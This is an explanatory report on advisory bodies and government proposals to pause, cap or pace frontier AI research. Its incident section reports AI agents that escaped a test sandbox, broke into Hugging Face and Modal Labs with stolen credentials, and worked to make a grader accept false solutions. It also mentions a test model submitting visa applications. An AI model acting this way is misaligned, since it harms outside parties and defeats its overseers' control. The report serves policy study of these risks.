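# Government advisory bodies on limiting advanced AI research

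## What it means to limit AI research, and who advises governments on it

A limit on AI research is a rule that forbids, caps or delays work on making AI systems more capable, whether or not the developer releases a product. Ordinary AI regulation allows that work but sets conditions on how companies do it, document it, test it, release the results or let customers use them. Governments get advice on both from advisory bodies, which are groups that a government or parliament sets up or commissions to study a question and recommend action. These bodies have no power to make rules themselves. The disputed rules mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing code to summarising a contract.

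### How a frontier model comes about

Researchers first try changes to a model's design, data or training method on a small scale and keep what helps before the company pays for a full training run. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, describes the steps that follow. Developers gather and clean a huge stock of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes that data while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and developers alternate between refining and testing until the model meets their specifications.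 They then add other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute, the usual measure of a run's size, is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Release gives outsiders access to the model, either through the company's servers or as a file that anyone can download. Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model within the company, before or without public release. Outsiders know little about internal deployment, which Bengio and colleagues single out as a gap in what the public and policymakers can see.

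The internal use that matters most here is automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test other AI systems. According to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, current systems already write software, analyse experiments and help develop future models, while humans stay in charge. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) would go further. AI systems would build more capable successors, which would then build their own successors, with little or no human involvement.

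A simplified calculation shows why the prospect worries people. Suppose a team needs twelve months to build a new generation of models, and each generation halves the time needed to build the next. The following generations take six months, then three, then six weeks, and however many follow, they all arrive within two years of the start. The halving is a strong assumption, because experiments need chips and electricity however capable the system that designs them. Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 progress could plateau for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

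### Four things a rule can act on

A rule can take hold at any of four points, and later sections place each advisory body's recommendations on this scale.

| What the rule acts on | A plain example |
|---|---|
| Use of a system | A hospital may not act on an AI system's diagnosis until a doctor has confirmed it. |
| Release | A developer may not sell access to a new model until outside testers have checked whether it helps people to make biological weapons. |
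| Training and internal deployment | A developer may not start a training run above a set amount of compute without a licence. |
| Research that makes systems more capable | A developer may spend no more than a set share of its computing power on AI systems that do AI research. |

Each successive row of the table concerns an earlier stage in a model's life, which is harder for a regulator to observe. The American government's interventions in mid-2026 fell near the top of the table. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Those measures governed who could have the models, but not whether either company could train the next one.

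Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also distinguishes between research and deployment. In September 2026, he argued that research itself is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Such a slowdown would affect only releases, and it would widen the gap between what a company has and what the public can see.

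A rule's place on the scale does not settle how strict it is. A duty to guard a model against theft during training is ordinary regulation, although it acts on training; a ban on the training run is a limit on research. Limits also come in several strengths:

- A pause, or moratorium, halts a defined kind of work for a set time or until some condition holds.
- A cap puts an upper bound on an activity, such as the compute that goes into automated AI research.
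- Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, or being ready to, without stopping it.

Any of these may come with a power to stop, which is a public body's legal authority to order a developer to halt the training, use or release of a system. Most also rely on independent verification, in which outside evaluators check the developer's safety claims.

### Why governments took up the question in 2026

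In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had attacked another firm during a test. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, that let it carry out a long task with little supervision. According to Nolan, the test involved two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity problems inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents found a previously unknown vulnerability, escaped the sandbox, and used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with the tests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Modal Labs as a second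 victim.

The first explanation for the attack on Hugging Face was that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. In August, investigators from the research nonprofit METR gave a fuller account. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents worked together on problems that were sometimes impossible to solve. They looked for ways to make an automated grader accept false solutions, divided up the work of studying it, and attacked Hugging Face as part of that effort. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the episode felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, an impression that others who read the same evidence may well not share.

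The evidence has limits. According to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms of METR's inquiry, restricting it to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, and letting the investigators into its offices for only a few days. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to review the records. Mother Jones reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

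OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable model that the company used only for internal research and never intended to release. Even a strict rule on use or release would not have covered that model, so only a rule on training or internal deployment could have applied to it.

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures at one count and more than 1,200 by Nolan's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.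 Society may need more time, they argue, but competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore ask the United States government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

That request falls in the bottom row of the table, research, but it is for tools rather than a rule. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Some individuals went further than the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted in Business Standard, wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and called for coordination to slow it. OpenAI itself was more guarded, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech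 employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

By September, company leaders were describing present problems. Dario Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm (one that behaves differently from what its developers intended) would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, though this is his own guess.

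Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Amodei says that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones.

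Amodei also uses "recursive self-improvement" for something that is already starting to happen, while humans still direct the work. In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asked for legislation with speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which is closer to the sense defined above. A law that used the term without "full" might forbid much of what the companies now do every day.

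Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all agreed with the September essay within a day, but their agreement bound nobody to slow down. Connor Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. The legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI also took up the idea, writing in a letter published in September that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

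President Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has seen no need for the whole industry to slow down. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long held that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the runaway that the letter's signatories fear is much further off, but his argument gives little reason to dismiss the Hugging Face attack, which did not require anything close to human-level intelligence.

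Trump's objection is harder to answer because the signatories also think that whoever slows down alone loses ground. They disagree with him about whether rivals could slow down together and check on one another. In the meantime, Amodei would keep advanced chips from China so that the United States does not lose its lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the passage that Alberto quotes, the Chinese newspaper Global Times interpreted this as an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline is far short of a slowdown that both sides can verify.

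### Who gives the advice

Five kinds of body advise governments on these questions, and they differ in how freely they can speak and how much they can see.

An expert group consists of researchers and practitioners whom a government appoints to answer a question. Its members keep their outside posts and can usually write what they think, but they work largely from public evidence, and the government need not reply unless the group's terms of appointment require it. The *International AI Safety Report* drew on an unusually large group, with more than 100 contributors and an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report is also unusually restrained, since the panel gives only technical feedback and the report makes no specific policy recommendations. California and Norway have convened smaller groups.

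A parliamentary committee is made up of legislators, often from several parties, and takes evidence from witnesses in public. It is independent of ministers, though party loyalty can weaken that independence. It is also the kind of advisory body most likely to get a government response. In the United Kingdom, ministers by convention reply to a Commons select committee within two months. Secret material is harder for most committees to obtain, and companies may volunteer little information.

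An executive task force, such as the White House's Super Intelligence Force, is part of the government and reports to its head. It has access to intelligence that the other bodies cannot see, and its advice reaches decision-makers most directly. But it is the least independent of these bodies, and the public may never read its advice.

Technical institutes employ scientists to test models, and their staff work for the government they advise. The best-known is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which also provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. Such an institute may examine a model before release and so gain knowledge that a committee of legislators lacks, but it needs the developer's consent unless the law gives it a right of access.

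A commissioned contractor is a private firm that a government department pays to investigate and report. The US State Department hired one for a study that appeared in 2024. The contract sets what the firm may see, and the department can publish the report, set it aside, or say it does not represent the department's views.

All five face the same obstacle when they turn from products to research, because a few companies hold most of the information they would need. METR's investigators had more access to OpenAI than most advisers get, but OpenAI still chose which week they could study. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, complained to The Indian Express that he could not tell whether the attack was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents only if they wish to. He backs oversight bills in Congress, including a proposed AI Kill Switch Act that would create a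 way to shut down dangerous models.

Governments mostly did not ask for advice on limiting AI research. The mandate from Bletchley Park was for an evidence base on general-purpose AI. National bodies examined risk, safety, oversight or national leadership in AI, and none seems to have begun with a mandate worded as limiting research. Any proposals to restrict research came up within those wider remits.

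## Early United States advice: the 2024 State Department report and the call for a Manhattan Project

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence with a mandate that favored developing AI over limiting it. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari describes the mission as maintaining the United States' advantage in AI. The commission worked for two years, heard classified and unclassified briefings, met hundreds of people from companies, universities and government, and published its final report in 2021. Bajraktari writes that nearly all its partners agreed that investing more in AI innovation was urgent and that there was a duty to let democratic principles guide its use. He says the commission took concerns about harm seriously, but he concludes that America should embrace AI and invest in it.

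The commission began acting on this view before its final report, working with members of Congress throughout to speed up the government's adoption of AI for national security. Federal policy moved in the same direction in 2022, when Congress approved subsidies for domestic chip factories and the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

### The Gladstone action plan

In 2024 Gladstone AI, the four-person company of brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, advised the United States government to forbid some training runs outright. The brothers, who had previously run an AI start-up, began briefing American officials on the risks of AI in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many of those officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. Late that year Gladstone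 reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors. Gladstone, whose view of the danger the bureau had already heard, won the $250,000 contract.

The plan appeared on 11 March 2024. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) say in *Defense in Depth* that they spent thirteen months on it and spoke with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud providers, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the frontier companies. The plan is a contractor's advice and never became government policy. A disclaimer on the first page attributes the views to the authors, not to the State Department or the United States government. The department did not answer TIME's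 requests for comment.

The 2024 State Department report warns of two dangers. The first, which it calls weaponisation, is that people use AI to carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The second is that developers lose control of their own systems. According to the report, competition will probably worsen both, because the first company to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) may take most of the profits. The report defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain, including making long-term plans that work in the real world.

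The 2024 report proposes a phased plan. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to follow frontier AI, impose interim safeguards on developers, create a task force to oversee them, and tighten controls on the supply of chips. The government would use the time gained to train officials, agree on warning signs, write contingency plans and fund safety research. From about the fourth year, Congress would put the safeguards into law under a new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to make rules and grant licences. Finally, the United States would extend the regime internationally through a treaty, an International AI Agency to verify compliance, and joint control of the chip supply chain with allies.

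Harris and colleagues describe how strict controls should be in terms of an AI breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train a system equal to the current best from scratch. Their example aims for 18 months, under worst-case assumptions, for a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. By one estimate, training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doing that in 18 months, or about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, would require about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If a good chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice, that is roughly 1,100 chips. To maintain the 18-month timeline, a government would have to notice anyone who assembled more than that without permission, and the number shrinks as better algorithms get the same result from less compute.

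### What the plan would have forbidden

TIME, which obtained the document before publication, describes two compute thresholds. A frontier developer would need the new agency's permission to train and deploy a model above the lower threshold, and training above the higher one would be illegal. The agency could raise the higher threshold once there was enough evidence that leading models were safe, or lower it if existing models proved to have dangerous capabilities. This cap would work much like a conditional pause, since nobody could legally train a model above it until the agency had enough safety evidence to raise it.

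The report also recommended that the authorities urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model and cheaply remove its safeguards. Edouard Harris, a co-author, told TIME that open source is generally "a wonderful phenomenon" and that the team had spent a long time trying to avoid making this recommendation. They kept it because a developer cannot take back published weights.

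| Proposal | What it acts on | How firmly the authors put it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for damage that AI systems cause | Use | Something the new law could include |
| Licence to deploy a model above the lower threshold | Release | Recommended |
| Ban on publishing the weights of powerful models | Release | For urgent consideration |
| Licence to train a model above the lower threshold | Training | Recommended |
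| Ban on training above the higher threshold | Training | Recommended, with the number left to the agency |
| Block on publishing research that makes algorithms more efficient | Research | For the agency to explore |

Only the proposal in the last row applies to research itself, and it would restrict only publication. A company could go on finding better algorithms as long as it kept them secret. The report acknowledged that such a rule might hurt the American AI industry and prove unworkable.

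The Gladstone Report also proposed emergency powers. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, says these ranged from suspending one company's licence to imposing a general moratorium, and that companies could sue for their losses if the government could not justify the order afterwards. Mowshowitz dislikes how the report framed these powers but still wants the government to have something like them.

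### The dispute over thresholds and evidence

Much of the public argument was about numbers that the authors say they never recommended. The full plan includes an example with tiers, which Mowshowitz describes before proposing higher figures.

| Tier in the example | Starts at | Consequence | Mowshowitz's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10²³ FLOP | Some duties, including a test of general knowledge that can move a model up a tier | 10²⁴ |
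| 3 | 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer apparently has to keep the weights secret | 10²⁵ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Too dangerous to develop for now | 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ |

GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall in the forbidden tier, although it had been on sale for a year. Mowshowitz objects that the regime would have set a limit below what the industry had already reached. TIME instead describes the example as a ceiling just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. That ceiling would still have blocked the next generation of models, for which some companies were planning to use 10 or 100 times as much compute.

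Replying on the authors' behalf under Mowshowitz's review, a commenter said that all the figures are examples of how to calculate a consistent set of thresholds, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that people will treat an example like a proposal, so the examples should use numbers one would actually want. His objection is reasonable, because a ceiling far above current models changes little for years, while one below them outlaws products already in use. By leaving the number to an agency, the authors left open how drastic their main recommendation was.

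Even Mowshowitz, who shares the report's worry and already agreed with most of its picture of the companies, thinks its evidence fails to persuade an informed sceptic. The report cites three of some 200 interviewees to support its claim that frontier companies have no adequate measures against loss of control. Those could be the three most worried, and he asks what share of all the interviewees thought their own company unprepared. Some interviewees put the chance of an AI catastrophe in 2024 alone at between 4 and 20 per cent. None occurred, which is consistent with those estimates, but the question was so loosely worded that Mowshowitz wondered whether an AI campaign that swung an election would count.

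In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, says he found both "a lot of hype" and many real threats in the report. The report's credibility may have suffered because its third author, Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, had left Gladstone to found a political action committee for AI safety, which launched on the day the report came out.

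Others doubted that the plan could work. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked in TIME whether a ban on open weights would just move the open-source community to Europe. Mowshowitz also expected low thresholds to push development abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries, and found nothing in the plan about why China would sign a treaty. On competitiveness, the plan says that the rules would not affect most AI companies, that avoiding a disaster requires some loss of speed, and that better security would help the United States by making its models harder to steal. The argument about theft seems to me the strongest, though it is a reason to guard the models rather than to stop training them.

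### What followed the plan

Allen thought a ban on large training runs "extremely unlikely" without some outside shock. At the time, a 2023 executive order required reporting on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it wanted the government to keep the option of restricting future models. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called for government support of open models.

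A kind of licensing did emerge in 2026, by another route. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces it to Anthropic's April announcement that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. In the think tank's view, the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June turned a voluntary framework into de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. The administration adopted none of the measures Harris and colleagues had asked for, which were a statute, an agency and published thresholds. It also put no ceiling on training, so Allen's forecast has so far been correct on the point he was asked about.

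### A Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence

Eight months after the Gladstone plan appeared, another advisory body told Congress to build AGI, which the plan had described as a danger. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) dates from 2000. Its mandate, quoted in its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), is to monitor and report on how trade and economic relations with China affect American national security. The USCC's report of 19 November 2024 made 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The first was a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

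Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would make the work a national priority, according to The Washington Times (2024). The commission gave no specific investment strategy, Tong reports in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Commissioner Jacob Helberg suggested quicker permits for data centres as one way government could help, because energy was holding back large training runs.

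Helberg argued from history, telling Tong that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He said China was racing towards AGI. Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, argued at a hearing that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a perpetual strategic disadvantage.

The word "perpetual" needs separate justification, because the United States built the atomic bomb first and lost its monopoly within four years. A lead in AI may last no longer if rivals can copy or steal the result. Mowshowitz wrote in 2024 that China got almost all its AI abilities from the United States, through spying, imitation and openly published models. If he was right, a faster American programme would also have sped up China's, at least until the companies could protect their work.

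Harris and colleagues had already warned that countries racing to build their own advanced AI could set off an arms race and make mass-casualty accidents and war more likely. A publicly announced American crash programme would give China a reason to start its own, if it had not already. The winner would also have to control the system it had built. Edmon Begoli, who directs AI security research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had told The Washington Times that April that he worried about a system pursuing the wrong aims so effectively that it hurts people. He was not commenting on the commission's proposal, but his worry applies to a system built by either country.

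None of this refutes Kuiken if China would race regardless of what America did. In that case, American restraint would give up the lead without making anyone safer. The commission's argument therefore depends on a judgement about Chinese intentions.

Congress does not appear to have funded such a programme. The closest initiative was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared in ambition to the Manhattan Project. It aims to speed up science with AI, not to acquire AGI.

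The commission's later reports give more attention to chips and related technologies. In the 2025 report, which all 12 members approved, the commission this time asked Congress for a sweeping initiative on quantum technology, with AI named alongside it, as Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports. It also asked Congress to consider bringing the offices that run export controls and sanctions into one body, because China was evading both, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*.

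The commission's research paper *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but questions whether restricting compute would hold China back. Open models need less computing power to deploy, and Chinese factories that use them produce industrial data that no competitor has. Even successful controls on training compute may therefore not stop China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing.

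The 2026 report came out on 18 November with 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). One chapter covers the AI "tech stack", the layers of hardware and software on which AI runs. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the commissioners found China's military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that they attributed most of the remaining gap in computing power to American export controls. They also found that Chinese companies were renting such chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. The Commerce Department moved to block this route at about the same time.

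### Why the advice pointed in opposite directions

The bodies were asked different questions. Congress asked the AI commission how to stay ahead and asked the USCC how dealings with China affect American security. A body with either mandate will look for danger in a rival's progress. Gladstone's client was an office that works to stop the spread of weapons, and it wanted to know whether AI posed the same kind of problem. Gladstone's plan reflects that concern, with licences, breakout times and an international agency to verify compliance.

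The groups also drew on different people. Government departments lent the AI commission civilian and military staff from the agencies that would use the technology. Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military, and Kuiken was a former Senate aide. Tong notes that the USCC is known for hawkish proposals. Gladstone made its money by briefing officials on AI, and spent a year listening to people inside the companies who were worried about safety. Each group had some interest in the answer it gave, which is a reason to check its arguments but not to dismiss them.

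The USCC and Harris and colleagues all took very powerful AI seriously, but they saw different dangers in the race to build it. Harris and colleagues thought the race itself was dangerous because it pushes developers to scale up before they know how to control the result, while the USCC feared that the United States would lose. Their disagreement depends on whether the first country to build AGI could control it. Finishing second might be a disaster for the United States if the winner could control AGI, but the order would hardly matter if nobody could.

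Gladstone wanted tighter export controls on chips as an interim safeguard. The USCC also supports export controls and credits the existing ones with holding China back. These controls limit AI research because they restrict how much computing power a developer can train with. The USCC supports that limit for Chinese developers but recommended expanding computing power for American ones.

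## The White House Super Intelligence Force and its science advisers

President Trump based the Super Intelligence Force on much the same premise as Congress's commissions, that the United States has to stay ahead. He announced the force on 4 October 2026 in a post that Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes at length. Its task is to coordinate the federal government so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect the interests of all Americans.

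The force's name can mislead, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. In an executive order of 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The existing legal definition of AI applies to the new term for now, so a court could interpret a federal ban on "super intelligence" research as covering even spam filters. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a replacement definition to Congress.

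Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. A lawyer, he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, from 2017 to 2020 and took up the intelligence post in August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes reconciling the cabinet's "fiercely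 divided" factions on AI as part of the job.

### The charter and its 120 days

The force has 120 days, but press accounts differ on when they began. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, The Wall Street Journal reported the figure on 3 October, before the announcement, and Trump's post the next day set no timeline. The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and formally adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from that adoption. The White House supports her count, saying that the meeting formally established the group for 120 days, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

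The force's 120-day deadline falls on 12 February 2027 if counted from 15 October, or on 1 February if counted from the announcement. The later date has better support. The deadline may slip, since the charter allows the work to continue beyond 120 days or pass to a government agency. By late November the force had apparently published no report.

Most of what the public knows about the charter comes from the Journal's reporting. The force is to study risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, along with biological threats. Its report to Trump should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

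At the October meeting the force divided up the work.

| Work | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Study of AI risks by the president's science advisers | David Sacks |
| Reporting of incidents by AI companies, and the government's response | Emil Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor |
| Law enforcement and consumer protection | Andrew Ferguson |
| Putting the White House Accord into practice | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |

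The effects of AI on jobs and the economy go to the Department of Labor.

### The science advisers' study

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) has up to 24 members from industry, universities and government. Its purpose is to give the president evidence-based recommendations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). The force asked PCAST to report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (uses of AI that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends), and "model control and accountability".

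A limit on research could most easily come up under model control. After the Hugging Face attack, any serious study of control has to cover what companies may do with unreleased models. But the advisers could also treat control as a matter of better monitoring and clearer liability, which would not limit research.

The council's membership makes the narrower reading more likely. According to OnMSFT, the first appointees included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Lisa Su of AMD and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Nvidia and AMD sell chips that a cap on training compute would make less valuable, and Zuckerberg has said he sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown. The appointees know the technology and its costs far better than most officials do, but if the council found no case for limits, people outside the industry would have good reason to question whether its members had looked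 for one.

In early November, the White House was still describing the study as one Trump had commissioned. The advisers would need to finish it well before 12 February for the force to use it.

### Reporting incidents and enforcing the law

Michael's committee has the most concrete job, which is to design a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", in the words of the White House account quoted by CNA. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Such reports are currently mostly voluntary.

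Stan reports that the force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and that in the week of the first meeting the force's leaders warned all companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". It is unclear what penalty a company would face for reporting late. Under its charter, the force is asked to consider whether the law should require companies to report incidents, but also to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. A general duty to report would probably need an act of Congress.

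Such a duty would be ordinary regulation, but it could help anyone who later wanted to limit research, as long as it covered incidents during training and internal deployment.

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memo dated 13 October, which it made public on 5 November. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force is meant to coordinate investigations and guard American AI against misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It will also advise on bills that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

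But misuse is only part of the problem. Prosecutors in a hacking case generally have to prove that somebody meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant for its agents to attack Hugging Face. A victim could sue for negligence, which might make companies more careful, but neither a lawsuit nor a prosecution offers an obvious way to stop a dangerous training run before it does damage.

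### What the White House Accord commits companies to

The force grew out of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump published on 29 September after a lunch with technology executives. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

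The auditors are to check whether systems work as their designers intended. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies also said they would work to keep their tools from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. These are sensible promises after the summer's incidents, but checking whether a model does what its designers intended doesn't assess whether they should be building it. A model trained to automate AI research would pass the audit if it did so quickly and obediently, even though this is what people calling for limits on research are worried about.

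Signing the Accord was voluntary, and it seems to have no legal force, though Trump calls it "morally binding". When he announced the Super Intelligence Force, he gave it no role in enforcing the Accord. The working group under Clayton and Cairncross is now responsible for putting the Accord into practice, but it can only ask companies to comply, and a company that refused an audit would break no law.

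The FTC's one possible way to intervene is to act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised its compliance while skipping the audits might therefore face a case. But the FTC would be punishing only the false claim, and a company could avoid the case by not claiming to comply.

The usefulness of outside auditors also depends on their access. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that AI companies can limit what independent evaluators see and stop using them. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their word.

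### How far the force can go

The force's charter, its chairman and the president would all be obstacles to a recommendation to limit research. Officials told the Journal that the force will treat industry as mainly responsible for managing AI risk. Asianet Newsable reports that the charter's aims include preventing overregulation that would stifle innovation and competition. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

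Bessent, a member of the force, has called industry leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful. He wants the companies to police themselves and come up with solutions, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*.

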